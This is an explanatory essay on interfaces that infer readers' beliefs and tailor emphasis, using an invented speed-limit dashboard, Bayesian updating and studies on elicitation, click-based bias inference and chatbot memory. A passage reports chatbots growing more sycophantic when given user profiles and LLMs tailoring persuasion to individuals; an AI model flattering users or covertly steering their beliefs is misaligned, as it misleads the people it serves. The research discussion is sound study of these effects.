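# When a display that adapts to a reader's beliefs becomes manipulative

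## What it means for a display to adapt to a reader's beliefs

A belief-adaptive display is an interface that estimates what a reader believes about a question and then changes how it presents information on that question. The interface can be a chart, a news feed, a page of search results or a chatbot's answer. The facts are the same for every reader, but the display varies which ones come first, which stand out and which take a few clicks to reach. Researchers have built such displays to help people draw sounder conclusions from statistics, and the same methods would also be useful to a political campaign or a company that sells advertising.

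In an invented example, a city lowers the speed limit on 40 streets and publishes the results on a web page, the speed-limit dashboard. Injuries have since fallen on 26 of the streets and risen on the other 14. Every figure on the page is true and available to any visitor, but something has to appear first. The page could open on a map with the 26 improved streets in bright green, or on a list that starts with the street where injuries rose most. A visitor who stays for twenty seconds will probably take away a different impression from each.

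The two openings show the same data but differ in emphasis, which is how prominent an item is because of its order, size, colour, annotation or place in the default view. In *Formalizing Emphasis in Information Visualization*, Hall, Perin and colleagues (2016) describe emphasis by sorting data points into a foreground, a background and sometimes a midground, according to their visual prominence. On the dashboard, the foreground might be the 26 green streets, the midground the other 14 in grey, and the background a table of yearly counts at the foot of the page. They also count leaving data out as a way to emphasise what remains, but the dashboard never does that. It would be easier to judge whether a page was manipulative if it hid the 14 streets than if it showed them second.

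### What the visitor already believes

Readers bring their own opinions to a display. In *Belief-Driven Data Journalism*, Nguyen, Shrestha and colleagues (2019) imagine two people reading the same article on gun crime in the United States. The left-leaning reader uses its charts to connect violence to the number of guns, the right-leaning reader connects it to mental illness, and they come away with different policies in mind.

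A reader's prior is what she believes, and how firmly, before she sees the information. Her posterior is what she believes afterwards. The normative posterior is what someone with her prior should believe after seeing the data, according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Kim, Kayongo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bayesian-Assisted Inference from Visualized Data* that for a proportion, the rule comes down to addition. For example, a mild doubter might guess that injuries fall on 30% of streets after a limit like this one, and hold that guess about as firmly as if she had watched ten such streets and seen injuries fall on three and rise on seven. Statisticians write her prior as Beta(4, 8), a curve over the possible shares in which each number is one more than the matching count. In the city's data, injuries fell on 26 streets and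 rose on 14. Adding these to her counts gives 29 falls and 21 rises, so the normative posterior is Beta(30, 22), and her best guess should move from 30% to 29 out of 50, or 58%.

A stubborn doubter might start from the same 30% but be as confident as if he had watched a hundred streets. The same addition gives 56 out of 140, so he should end up at 40%. An enthusiast whose prior amounts to nine falls in ten streets should come down from 90% to 70%. All three readers still disagree after reading the dashboard correctly.

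The stubborn doubter, then, has a strong prior, which is different from a bias. A bias is a systematic departure from how a reader ought to weigh evidence, such as treating 40 streets as if they were five. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation also assumes that the new data and the reader's prior are equally credible. A visitor who suspects that the city picked streets where injuries were likely to fall anyway has a reason to revise their belief less than the calculation prescribes.

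The system works with a belief estimate, which is a guess at the reader's prior or her bias, because it can't look up her prior directly. It gets this estimate by asking her or by inferring it from what she does.

### One loop, four versions

A visitor clicks on four streets where injuries rose, and the system estimates that she doubts the limit. The people who run the page have given the system an aim, for example to bring her closer to the normative posterior. It pursues that aim by changing what the page emphasises, in this case moving the map of the 26 improved streets to the top. Then it records what she does next, revises the estimate and repeats the process. Unless she answers a question, the system records only her behaviour, such as lingering on the map, which doesn't show whether she changed her mind.

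Four versions of the dashboard run this loop with different aims and different ways of arriving at the estimate.

| Version | Belief estimate | Aim | Change in emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open assistant | Asks the visitor | Show her how the data bear on her own belief | Puts her answer next to the result and explains the gap |
| Silent corrector | Infers it from behaviour, without telling her | Bring her belief closer to what the evidence supports | Highlights the streets she seems to neglect |
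| Advocate | Infers it in the same way | Win her support for the speed limit | Highlights whatever seems likely to persuade her |
| Engagement optimiser | Has none as such, only a prediction of what she will click | Hold her attention | Highlights whatever keeps her on the page |

Displays similar to the open assistant already exist. Kim and colleagues built one for health and opinion statistics. It asks for the reader's prior, then shows the data with one of two aids: a sentence comparing how much information the data and her prior contain, or a picture of the normative posterior with a short explanation of how it was derived. Newspapers have used a simpler form for years. In the *New York Times* feature "You Draw It", readers drew a line on an empty chart to show how they thought parents' income related to children's chances of attending college, and the page then laid the true line over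 theirs. *VIBE* (Mahajan, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classified 24 news graphics that ask for readers' beliefs and found that none asked how sure readers were. Such graphics can show a reader her error, but they do not collect enough information to work out how much she should change her belief.

A publisher that openly asks readers for their beliefs can still use the answers in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues list surprising the reader among the legitimate goals of these graphics, since a visible gap between guess and fact makes people curious. They also observe that a news organisation could use the beliefs it collects to design later pieces for "maximum surprise or belief change". With that small change, the open assistant would become an engagement optimiser or an advocate.

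The silent corrector is even-handed in that it emphasizes the 26 streets for a visitor who seems to overlook improvements and the 14 for one who seems to overlook deteriorations. The advocate does not need to challenge supporters, but for each doubter it selects the true fact most likely to persuade them. A parent may see the streets near schools where injuries fell, while a shopkeeper may see a different fact. Current AI systems can tailor arguments this way in conversation. In the experiment behind *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its investment arguments to each participant's demographic and value profile, while its recommendation and evidence stayed fixed.

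The engagement optimiser differs from the others because nobody at the city has chosen a belief to promote. But what people click on often depends on what they believe. If people who distrust the council spend longer on pages about the 14 streets, the system will show them more about those streets, and its prediction of their clicks will serve as an estimate of their beliefs, even though no engineer called it that.

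### Taste, common framing and false data

A music service that offers jazz to jazz lovers also adapts to the person, but it adapts to preferences rather than beliefs. Mahajan and colleagues point out that people often construct a preference when asked for it, whereas a prior is already there. More importantly here, a belief about injuries on 40 streets can be mistaken in a way that a fondness for jazz cannot. A system that sets out to correct beliefs therefore needs a view of what the reader ought to conclude, which a jazz recommender doesn't need. The engagement optimiser treats beliefs as if they were tastes, so it shows gloomy readers more bad news.

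Who starts the change also matters. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) write about robots in *Responsible Personalisation*, but their terms also apply to displays. They reserve "customisation" for changes the user specifies, "adaptation" for responses to circumstances, and "personalisation" for changes based on an inferred model of one individual. A visitor who sorts the dashboard's table by district customises it. A page that enlarges its type on a phone adapts to the device. The silent corrector and the advocate personalise, which by this definition usually happens without explicit input from the user. Andriella and colleagues treat the three as regions on a continuum, and a real dashboard could easily do all three in one visit.

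Framing can also be the same for everybody. Suppose the city prints one poster, "Safer on 26 streets", and hangs it at every bus stop. The poster is slanted, perhaps badly, but everyone sees the same slant, so an opposition councillor can photograph it and hang up a poster about the other 14 streets. A page that looks different to each visitor is harder to counter this way, because neighbours who compare notes may not realise they saw different pages.

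If the dashboard falsely reported improvement on 30 streets, the city would be lying, and the usual objections to lying would apply. Belief-adaptive displays are harder to judge because a fact-checker could check all four versions and find no errors.

### Why unavoidable emphasis is a weak excuse

The city might reply that it cannot help emphasising something, and it would be right about that. Hullman and Diakopoulos (2011), in *Visualization Rhetoric*, examined 51 professionally made graphics, many of them from international news outlets, and found editorial choices at four layers: the data, their visual form, the annotations and the interactive controls. They conclude that "a rhetorical dimension is present in any design". The dashboard reflects such choices at every layer. It counts streets rather than injuries, colours one group green, captions only some streets and offers only certain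 views in its menu. Even listing the streets alphabetically would emphasise some of them, because those beginning with A would appear at the top of the page.

Correll (2018) argues in *Ethical Dimensions of Visualization Research* that data are not neutral either, because somebody always collects them for some purpose. Correll also cites evidence that a slanted title can affect what people remember of a chart even when they have forgotten the title. So plain-looking pages also influence readers, sometimes without their knowledge.

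A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein define it, is any feature of the setting of a choice that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing the economic incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the cake. Ivanković and Moles, in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, summarise the moral argument for nudging: if the setting will influence people whatever anyone does, then whoever arranges it should arrange it for their good. Opponents answer that a setting someone has changed to produce an effect differs morally from one that merely happens to have an effect. A stronger version of this reply is that the intentional designer substitutes his own judgement for other people's. Pedersen (2022) reports this version and argues against it in *In Defense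 of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*.

The defenders are right that a display shown to everyone also influences its readers. Once the city knows that opening with a map of improvements makes visitors more favourable and opening with a list of deteriorations makes them less so, it is responsible for the effect of whichever it keeps. But although the page must emphasise something, the city does not have to vary that emphasis according to a guess about what each visitor believes. It could choose one defensible opening view and show it to everyone. Tailoring therefore needs its own justification, which the silent corrector may have if it really does leave people better informed.

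Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, illustrates the difference with a cafeteria that rearranges its food for every person who walks in. A physical cafeteria could hardly do this, but websites do it routinely. Susser adds that people who are used to a technology stop noticing it and attend to what they are using it for, as a carpenter attends to the nail rather than the hammer. Likewise, a visitor to the dashboard attends to the streets and has little reason to ask why these ones are at the top.

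*‘Hypernudge’* (2016), by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is an early statement of this worry. It compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump is a static nudge, the same for every vehicle, including an ambulance. Drivers are also free to ignore Google Maps, but when a driver misses a turning, it recalculates the route from her new position and the current traffic. Yeung coined "hypernudge" for influence that, like Google Maps, keeps reconfiguring a person's choices in response to data about her and about everyone else. A hypernudge has the three parts that theorists of regulation find in any control system, which are a way to gather information, a goal, and a means of changing behaviour. The dashboard's loop has them too. Yeung considered hypernudges more troubling than speed humps partly because a hump affects a vehicle or two at a time, while a single change at Facebook can affect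 millions of people at once.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback. Mills argues that personalisation alone is not enough, and gives the example of text messages that remind students to begin, finish or check an application for financial aid, depending on how far each has got. By this definition, a dashboard that estimates a visitor's belief and rearranges itself to suit is a hypernudge if it keeps doing both, but not if it does so only once. Yeung and Mills are also concerned mainly with what people choose and do, whereas the dashboard may change only a visitor's opinion of the speed limit.

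All four versions could show the mild doubter the same map of 26 green streets. The open assistant would show it because she answered 30% and the city's figure is 65%, the silent corrector because she seems to overlook improvements, the advocate because the map wins people over, and the engagement optimiser because visitors with similar click histories tend to stay when shown it. With the enthusiast, the silent corrector brings up the 14 streets, the advocate leaves them where they are, and the engagement optimiser might do either. Because different versions can produce the same page, a screenshot of one visitor's page cannot reveal which version produced it. If some versions are manipulative, in the rough sense of wrongfully influencing what people believe or how they weigh evidence, the wrong must depend on something besides what the page shows. It could be the version's aim, its silence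 about the tailoring, its uninvited guess about what the visitor thinks, or its effect on the visitor's reasoning, and philosophers disagree about which of these counts. Which features, if any, make a version of the dashboard manipulative when every figure on it is true and accessible?

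## How systems estimate beliefs and change emphasis

Some systems ask a reader what she believes, which researchers call elicitation. This interrupts her, but it can capture how sure she is as well as what she thinks, and she knows that she has answered. Other systems infer her beliefs from her behaviour, which takes no effort on her part and usually gives her no sign that it is happening. That makes inference attractive for commercial products, but the most careful experiment used a system that asks.

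### Asking for a best guess and a range

In the interface that Kim and colleagues built, the reader answers two questions about a percentage. She first types her best guess, and a slider with two handles appears around it. She then drags the handles until the range between them reflects her uncertainty. A reader guessing at random should leave it at 0 to 100%. A sentence above the slider restates her answer, for example that the figure is almost certainly between 15% and 33% and most likely around 23%. Moving one handle also moves the other, because the program accepts only ranges that fit a Beta distribution, the family of curves that represented the mild doubter's prior.

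A Beta distribution has two parameters, α and β. The program treats the best guess as the peak of the curve, ω, and uses the width of the range to set the sum κ = α + β. A narrower range gives a larger sum. The two parameters then follow:

α = ω(κ − 2) + 1

β = (1 − ω)(κ − 2) + 1

Kim and colleagues give an example about dementia. A reader guesses that 10% of residents in American assisted living centres have Alzheimer's disease, but she is as unsure as if she had met only ten residents, one of whom had it. Here ω is 0.1 and κ is 12, so her prior is Beta(2, 10), and a range that covers 95% of it runs from about 2% to 41%. She then sees records from a chain of centres where 420 of 1,000 residents have dementia. Bayes' rule adds cases to cases and non-cases to non-cases:

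1 + 420 = 421 cases

9 + 580 = 589 non-cases

Each parameter is one more than its count, so the normative posterior is Beta(422, 590), which peaks at 421 out of 1,010, or 41.7%. She should therefore give up almost all of her original guess. She should also become much surer, since the 95% range shrinks to roughly 39% to 45%.

Most people can't do this in their heads, so the interface offers two aids. The first, which Kim and colleagues call an uncertainty analogy, is a sentence that compares the data with the reader's prior. The program divides the larger of κ and the sample size by the smaller. In the dementia example, the reader would read that the data contain about 83 times more information than her prior beliefs. For the mild doubter, with a prior of Beta(4, 8) and a sample of 40 streets, the figure would be about 3.3. The second aid, the posterior visualisation, draws the normative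 posterior as a shaded band and includes the analogy in its explanation. With only the analogy, a reader still has to work out where her belief should end up.

### The experiment on 4,800 people

There was already some evidence that readers needed the help. Kim, Walls and colleagues (2019) found in *A Bayesian Cognition Approach to Improve Data Visualization* that people's beliefs after seeing a chart of survey results came close to Bayes' rule on average, though many individuals strayed from it. When the survey sample was very large, even the average belief strayed from the rule.

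For the 2020 experiment, the researchers registered their conditions, sample sizes and analysis in advance and recruited 4,800 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant saw one of four datasets, which paired one of two percentages with a sample of either 158 or 5,208 people. One percentage was the share of assisted living residents with dementia (42%), which the introduction attributed to a national health agency. The other was the share of adults who think third-trimester abortion should be illegal in all circumstances (37%), which it attributed to a media outlet. The researchers chose these topics because, in a preliminary test with six topics, 200 people had picked the dementia figure least often as the more likely target of manipulation and the abortion figure most often.

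Four groups stated a prior and then saw one of four displays: the bare percentage with its sample size, the percentage with a shaded band for its uncertainty, the band with the analogy, or the band with the posterior visualisation. Two more groups saw the first two displays without stating a prior. Everyone then gave an updated guess and range. For the groups that had stated a prior, Kim and colleagues used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each person's answer was from their own normative posterior. The divergence increases when the guess is further from the centre of that posterior, and when the range is too wide or too narrow.

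The table compares each aid with the shaded band alone. The numbers are Cohen's d, the size of the improvement in standard deviations.

| Dataset | Sample | Uncertainty analogy | Posterior visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 158 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Dementia | 5,208 | No reliable gain | 0.21 |
| Abortion | 158 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Abortion | 5,208 | No reliable gain | No reliable gain |

These effects are small to moderate. With a d of 0.33, a randomly chosen person with the aid will be closer to Bayes' rule than a randomly chosen person without it 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if the aid had no effect. Kim and colleagues add that the gain of 0.21 on the large dementia dataset may be too small to matter in practice.

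The failure on the large abortion dataset has at least two possible explanations. First, the aids may have mostly corrected the wrong problem. Participants updated their best guesses fairly well, but they stayed much less certain than the evidence warranted, especially when the dataset had 5,208 respondents, and neither aid clearly fixed that. Second, participants who suspected manipulation may have discounted the data. A supplementary analysis partially supported this explanation. If it is correct, some of the measured error may not be error, because the normative posterior assumes the data are trustworthy, so even well-founded scepticism registers as error.

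Asking people what they already believe may help even without the aids. On all four datasets, participants who had stated a prior came closer to Bayes' rule than those who hadn't. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers had to assign a common prior to everyone they didn't ask.

Later work has done more to extend how systems ask about beliefs than to extend the aids they provide. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (2023), participants drew the relationship they expected between two variables, then saw their drawing next to a sample of data. They reached fewer false conclusions than people who had not drawn anything. In *When do data visualizations persuade?* (2023), participants reported their beliefs about relationships between variables before and after seeing a chart. Their beliefs changed more the further they had started from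 the data. With *PriorWeaver* (2025), analysts build a small imaginary dataset that looks like the real data they expect, instead of setting a slider, and the program derives a prior from it.

A system can estimate a reader's prior from one round of questions. To estimate her bias, it has to ask again after she has seen the data and compare her answer with the normative posterior. Kim and colleagues suggest doing this over several charts, because economists have found that a person's tendency to cling to a prior or overreact to new data is fairly stable. Designers could then tailor a display to people who habitually under-react.

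### Inferring from what a reader inspects

Few visitors to a city web page will set a slider once, let alone twice. When someone has been examining data for a while, Kim and colleagues propose inferring her prior beliefs from what she has already looked at.

One study gives some reason to expect this to work. In *Information sampling and Bayesian belief formation in statistical judgment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked people's eyes in four experiments while they read graphs such as scatterplots. When the researchers gave a Bayesian model only the points a participant had looked at, the model predicted the participant's judgement, including its errors, with high accuracy. On this account, people make errors because they look at a skewed sample of the points, even though they reason well enough from that sample.

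A web page usually has no eye tracker, so it uses clicks and hovers. Ha, Monadjemi and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Comparison of User Modeling Techniques for Predicting Data Interaction*, reviewed several measures based on such interactions and found that all of those that detect bias compare the points a person has inspected with the whole dataset. *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021) gives the example of a dataset of politicians who average nine years of experience. A user who opens almost only the profiles of politicians with more than 15 years gets a high bias score for "experience" on a scale from 0 to 1.

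Suppose a visitor to the speed-limit dashboard makes 20 clicks, 12 of them on streets where injuries rose. Those streets are 35% of the data and 60% of her clicks. One measure, attribute distribution, uses a standard statistical test to ask how often clicks made at random would be at least this lopsided. The answer is about 2% of the time, and the score is one minus that, or 0.98. A second measure is the Hellinger distance, where p stands for each group's share of the data and q for its share of the clicks:

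H = √(½ Σ(√p − √q)²)

For this visitor, the Hellinger distance is 0.18. If she continues in the same proportions to 40 clicks, her attribute distribution score rises to 0.999, while the Hellinger distance stays at 0.18. This is because attribute distribution reflects how confident the system can be that her clicks are not a fair sample, while the Hellinger distance reflects how lopsided they are. An attribute distribution score of 0.98 therefore does not mean "extremely biased".

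*Competing Models* (2020) describes a system that estimates which attributes are guiding a reader's clicks. On the dashboard, these might be the direction of change, the district and whether there is a school nearby. The system sets up eight models, one for each combination of the three attributes, including none of them. It gives each model a probability and updates all eight probabilities after every click. Its score for "direction of change" is the total probability of the four models that include it. In the paper's example, someone searches a crime map for sex crimes in one neighbourhood, and the algorithm soon identifies location and type of crime, but not time of day, as the attributes that matter.

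All of these measures need a baseline for unbiased behaviour. In the usual one, every data point is equally likely to attract a click, though *Lumos* (2021) lets its users set a different baseline. A road engineer looking for problems ought to spend more time on the 14 streets, but under the usual baseline this would count as bias. That baseline also doesn't account for layout, and a street at the top of the page attracts clicks whatever the visitor thinks. Once a dashboard starts rearranging itself, some of the behaviour it records will be a response to those changes.

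The system can use the result openly or quietly. The tool in *Left, Right, and Gender* shows people a trace of their own activity while they are still deciding. *SuperProvenanceWidgets* (2026), a software toolkit for data analysis, can similarly mark the filters a user has never touched. Developers can also have it list neglected filters first. This reordering changes emphasis on the user's behalf, as the silent corrector does, while the marks let her judge whether she has missed anything.

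These researchers use "exploration bias" to mean uneven attention, not poor weighing of evidence, and Ha and colleagues acknowledge that it may be intentional. The visitor with 12 clicks on the worsened streets could be a doubter, a supporter preparing to argue with one, or someone who lives nearby. The system needs a theory of why she clicked before it can infer her opinion of the speed limit.

### From browsing traces to a persona

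Gena (2026) argues in *Mind Modeling* that systems should state such theories explicitly. Mind modelling means keeping a set of revisable hypotheses about a user's beliefs, intentions, emotions and knowledge, each with a degree of confidence, and treating behaviour as evidence for or against them. Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with daily medication. At a routine check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills. The robot considers three explanations instead of recording her as an unreliable patient. She may believe she has already taken them, she may have forgotten or be unsure, or she may be avoiding the subject. The robot then asks her tentatively and uses her answer to update all three hypotheses, so inference determines what to ask and elicitation resolves the question. Gena proposes the framework without testing it empirically, and warns that such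 a system could over-interpret people or act on guesses with unwarranted confidence.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for shopping, built by a team at the bank JPMorganChase. It uses a large language model to infer what people were thinking from what they did on Amazon. Psychologists call the ability to attribute mental states to others "theory of mind", and "inverse" means that the system reasons from actions back to beliefs. The pipeline has five stages.

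1. It turns each recorded action into a sentence, such as "User selected the 'Cedar Wood (Square Ceramic)' color option."
2. It reconstructs what else was on the page and sorts the alternatives into main choices, secondary choices and irrelevant ones. A choice reveals more when the system knows what the shopper passed over.
3. It infers beliefs that would explain the choice. When a shopper picked one decorative air freshener from eight variants, the model concluded that she valued subtle luxury and aesthetic harmony. It also reads whole sessions: 33 actions involving a bicycle tail light and handlebar tape became a dedicated cyclist who puts safety first and compares products methodically.
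4. It prunes the list. Shoppers in the study generated between 337 and 3,167 candidate statements each, and the program keeps at most 50. It removes near-duplicates and favours statements that are unusual for that shopper and differ from those already chosen.
5. It writes seven different personas that could each account for the surviving statements, then combines their predictions, giving more weight to those with better evidence. Where the evidence is weak, the prediction falls back towards the average for the general population.

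The second stage partly addresses the layout problem because the model takes into account what the shopper could see when she clicked. The fifth applies Gena's principle of holding several explanations at once, which helped. When Chen and colleagues had the model commit to a single persona instead, its personality estimates were worse than assuming everyone was average.

Chen and colleagues tested the pipeline on 46 shoppers whose browsing records came with interviews and questionnaires, then used the personas to lay out a prototype banking app for Apple's headset. The app has three panels. The middle one holds main tasks and shopping offers, the left one has tools such as budgeting, and the right one presents products such as credit cards. If the persona suggests a tight budget, the app brings spending breakdowns and savings trackers to the front. If it suggests an investor, the app brings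 up portfolio summaries and market alerts. When the customer moves or dismisses an item, the system revises the persona in response. Chen and colleagues present the app as an illustration and leave a comparison with a standard layout to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the personal layouts help customers.

Most of what this pipeline calls beliefs are tastes, habits and traits. None of the examples is a belief that could turn out to be false, such as the belief that speed limits reduce injuries. But none of the five stages is specific to shopping. Given a record of which streets and articles a resident had opened and which she had skipped, the same prompts could produce a sentence like "Suspects that the council exaggerates its successes." Cost is a bigger obstacle for now. Each persona took about 622 calls to the language model and cost around $79 at April 2026 prices, and a city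 is unlikely to spend that on a visitor who stays for twenty seconds. However, Chen and colleagues had not tried to make the process efficient, and each persona only has to be built once.

### Chatbots that remember

A chatbot can estimate beliefs more easily, because people tell it what they think. Many assistants now keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the system feeds back to the language model in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,050 such notes from people who requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. ChatGPT wrote 96% of the notes without an explicit request. About half recorded something about the user's mental life. Of these, 73% described desires and 11% described beliefs, including values and self-image. Roughly 6% of all the notes therefore concerned a belief.

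Users have less control over these notes than they might expect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether planting political opinions in ChatGPT's memory would change its answers. Repeating a statement ten times did not get it stored, but discussing the opinion at length and answering the chatbot's questions did. The list of notes that users can open is also incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five commercial assistants, specific questions drew out more stored facts about a user than the visible memory contained.

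A chatbot sets emphasis by what it mentions first, which considerations it dwells on and how readily it agrees. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how these change when a model has information about its user. They had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 queries each, and summarized each student's conversations in a memory profile. Then they gave five models ten personal dilemmas in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Without a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to suggest any fault in 30% of its replies. Adding a profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1, the most recent of the five, showed no significant change.

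A second part of the study more closely resembles the dashboard. Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain a possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration or taxes, with and without a student's chat history. The students rated how well each explanation matched their own politics. Including the history brought the explanations closer to the students' politics only where the model could also describe the students' views accurately. The researchers had not told the models to match anyone's opinions, but a model that could estimate a student's beliefs well tended to adapt to them anyway.

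In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect weakened when a long stretch of other text separated the user's profile from the question. In *OP-Bench* (2026), chatbots used more deferential and agreeable language with memory than without it, whatever the user's background.

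### Choosing the target

To choose a layout, the system needs an estimate of the reader's beliefs, a prediction of how each possible layout would affect that reader, and a target that defines which effect is best. A result from He and colleagues helps with the prediction. If people's conclusions follow from the points they look at, a designer who directs their gaze can anticipate the conclusion. They write in their abstract that statistical judgements can be "quantitatively predicted and manipulated", and list data visualisation among the uses.

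Which layout a system chooses for the stubborn doubter depends on its target. Suppose opening with the map of improved streets would move him from 30% to 50%, when his normative posterior is 40%. The silent corrector should reject that layout and look for one that moves him less, because it would take him past what the evidence supports. The advocate should use it, and would rank a layout that took him to 80% higher still. The engagement optimiser compares layouts only by how long he would stay. All three could work from the same estimate of what he believes, and switching between them might only require changing one line of code.

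Accuracy is the hardest of these targets, because somebody has to work out the right conclusion for each reader. *To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis, we need theories* (2021) points out that this kind of Bayesian guidance works within a model specified beforehand. The figure of 40% depends on counting each street as one observation, and a statistician who counted injuries instead might get a different figure. An operator who aims for persuasion or attention needs no such model, and can try different layouts, record which ones win support or keep people on the page, and repeat whatever works.

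Training may have steered commercial chatbots towards a target that nobody chose for its effect on beliefs. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) attributes their tendency to validate users to training that rewards helpfulness and engagement, and warns that this validation can entrench what people already think. But language models can also change beliefs. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) cites experiments in which models tailored messages to individuals to change their beliefs, and one in which conversations with a model swayed registered voters' opinions of political candidates.

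The choice of target also affects how good the estimate has to be. An advocate needs to do little more than identify the doubters, and clicks may be enough for that. A corrector has to estimate how firmly each doubter holds the belief, since the mild doubter should end up at 58% and the stubborn one at 40%. Kim and colleagues' slider collects this directly, but two people who both think the limit probably failed can produce the same clicks even if one is much surer than the other.

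## Bias, and the cost of estimating it wrongly

Suppose three visitors to the speed-limit dashboard arrive believing that injuries decrease on about 25% of streets after a limit like this one, and leave believing the figure is about 43%. A system that compared their answers before and after would record the same change for all three, even though only one of them has made a clear mistake.

The firm visitor holds her prior of 25% about six times as firmly as the other two visitors hold theirs, so Bayes' rule moves her only to 43%. The wary visitor has a weak prior, but he suspects that the city picked favourable streets, so he gives the 40 streets the weight of six or seven. Whether his distrust is justified depends on how the city chose the streets. The biased visitor has the same weak prior and doesn't distrust the data, but she gives each street where injuries fell half the weight of a street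 where they rose.

| Visitor | Prior | How the visitor counts the data | Belief afterwards | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | Beta(12.4, 37.2) | 26 falls, 14 rises | Beta(38.4, 51.2) | 43% |
| Wary | Beta(2, 6) | 4.2 falls, 2.3 rises | Beta(6.2, 8.3) | 43% |
| Biased | Beta(2, 6) | 13 falls, 14 rises | Beta(15, 20) | 43% |

These figures are invented, and they use the mean of each Beta distribution, α/(α + β), where earlier examples used its peak.

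Multiplying the prior by six has the same effect on the mean as dividing the data by six. Best guesses alone therefore can't distinguish the firm visitor from the wary one, but asking how certain they are can. After seeing the data, the firm visitor is sure of her answer to within about 10 percentage points, and the wary visitor only to within about 25. The difference matters because the firm visitor needs more data, the wary one needs an account of how the city chose the streets, and the biased one needs a fairer count. If the page made falls count double for everybody, the biased visitor would reach the right answer, 58%, but the other two would go to 56%, which is 13 points too far.

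Political scientists have the same difficulty with voters. Little and Nunnari (2025) explain in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that rational and motivated learning often look similar. Their test uses the order of information. Someone who follows Bayes' rule ends up with the same belief whichever fact comes first, so if order matters, one fact may have changed her motive for dealing with the next. But this test would miss the biased visitor above, who halves every fall regardless of order. Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that researchers can settle the question only by manipulating people's motives in an experiment, and that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Telling motivated from rational learning using only a few clicks on a web page will be even harder.

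### Beliefs do distort chart reading

There is good evidence that what people believe affects what they report seeing. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) showed participants the same four scatterplots twice and asked how strong the correlation was, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The first time, the axes were labeled only X and Y, and people's estimates were quite accurate. The second time, they named real topics, such as gun ownership and violent crime, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. People overestimated the correlation by about 0.1 if they believed the two things were related, and underestimated it by about 0.1 if they didn't.

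About 300 people took part in each of the two main experiments. Participants reported their beliefs before seeing the charts in one experiment and afterwards in the other, and the results were nearly the same. A control experiment, in which 153 people saw letters both times, ruled out the passage of time as the explanation. The researchers found no sign that the effect depended on the topic, so it doesn't seem to require strong political feelings.

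This looks more like bias than a strong prior, because the task was to judge the dots on the screen, not the state of the world. Still, Xiong and colleagues leave the mechanism open. Participants may have paid more attention to dots that fitted their belief, or they may have been unsure of the exact number and chosen one from the end of the plausible range that suited their expectations. A reader who can't quite make out a figure and relies on what she already knows is roughly following Bayes' rule.

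*Contextualization or Rationalization?* (Wang, Borland and colleagues, 2026) studied charts that support two readings equally well. The dots formed both a rising trend and separate clusters, and ten people in a pilot had split five to five over which pattern stood out. The researchers then put different labels on the same dots and asked 60 people online and 10 in person what they noticed. When the pattern was strong and the labels suggested an obvious cause, such as horsepower and car price, 12 of 30 main observations used causal wording like "leads to". When the same pattern was labeled as savings and credit risk, nobody used causal wording.

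The interviews show how people arrived at their readings. When a chart fitted their expectations, they added detail to it, for example by supposing that the dots with the highest prices were race cars. When a strong pattern contradicted their expectations, they tried to explain it away. Wang and colleagues call the first response contextualisation and the second rationalisation. One participant, surprised that people with more savings were a higher credit risk, guessed that the data came from people who like taking risks. All ten interviewees both contextualised and rationalised at some point. Three also refused to believe a chart, and one of them wrote "Don't trust it" beside a trend linking coffee to good grades.

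The participant who distrusted the coffee chart was right. The researchers had attached the labels to artificial or unrelated data, and at the end they told everyone that none of the relationships was real. A system that measured her bias by how little the chart changed her belief would have counted her correct doubt as bias. The study also relied on what most people believe about each pair of topics and did not ask participants for their own priors, so it can't establish how much any of them should have changed their beliefs.

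### The case against assuming error

Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, think their field is too quick to find fault with readers. They examined 112 papers on visualisation and cognitive bias from roughly the past decade and classed 71 as largely negative about human judgement, only three as balanced and none as wholly positive. They classified the papers by looking for words such as "irrational" and "faulty", so the counts measure tone and don't show that any particular finding is wrong.

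Their stronger argument is that when people depart from a normative model, researchers tend to fault the people, though the model may not suit the task. If the wary visitor's suspicion is justified, the dashboard's 58% is the wrong standard for him.

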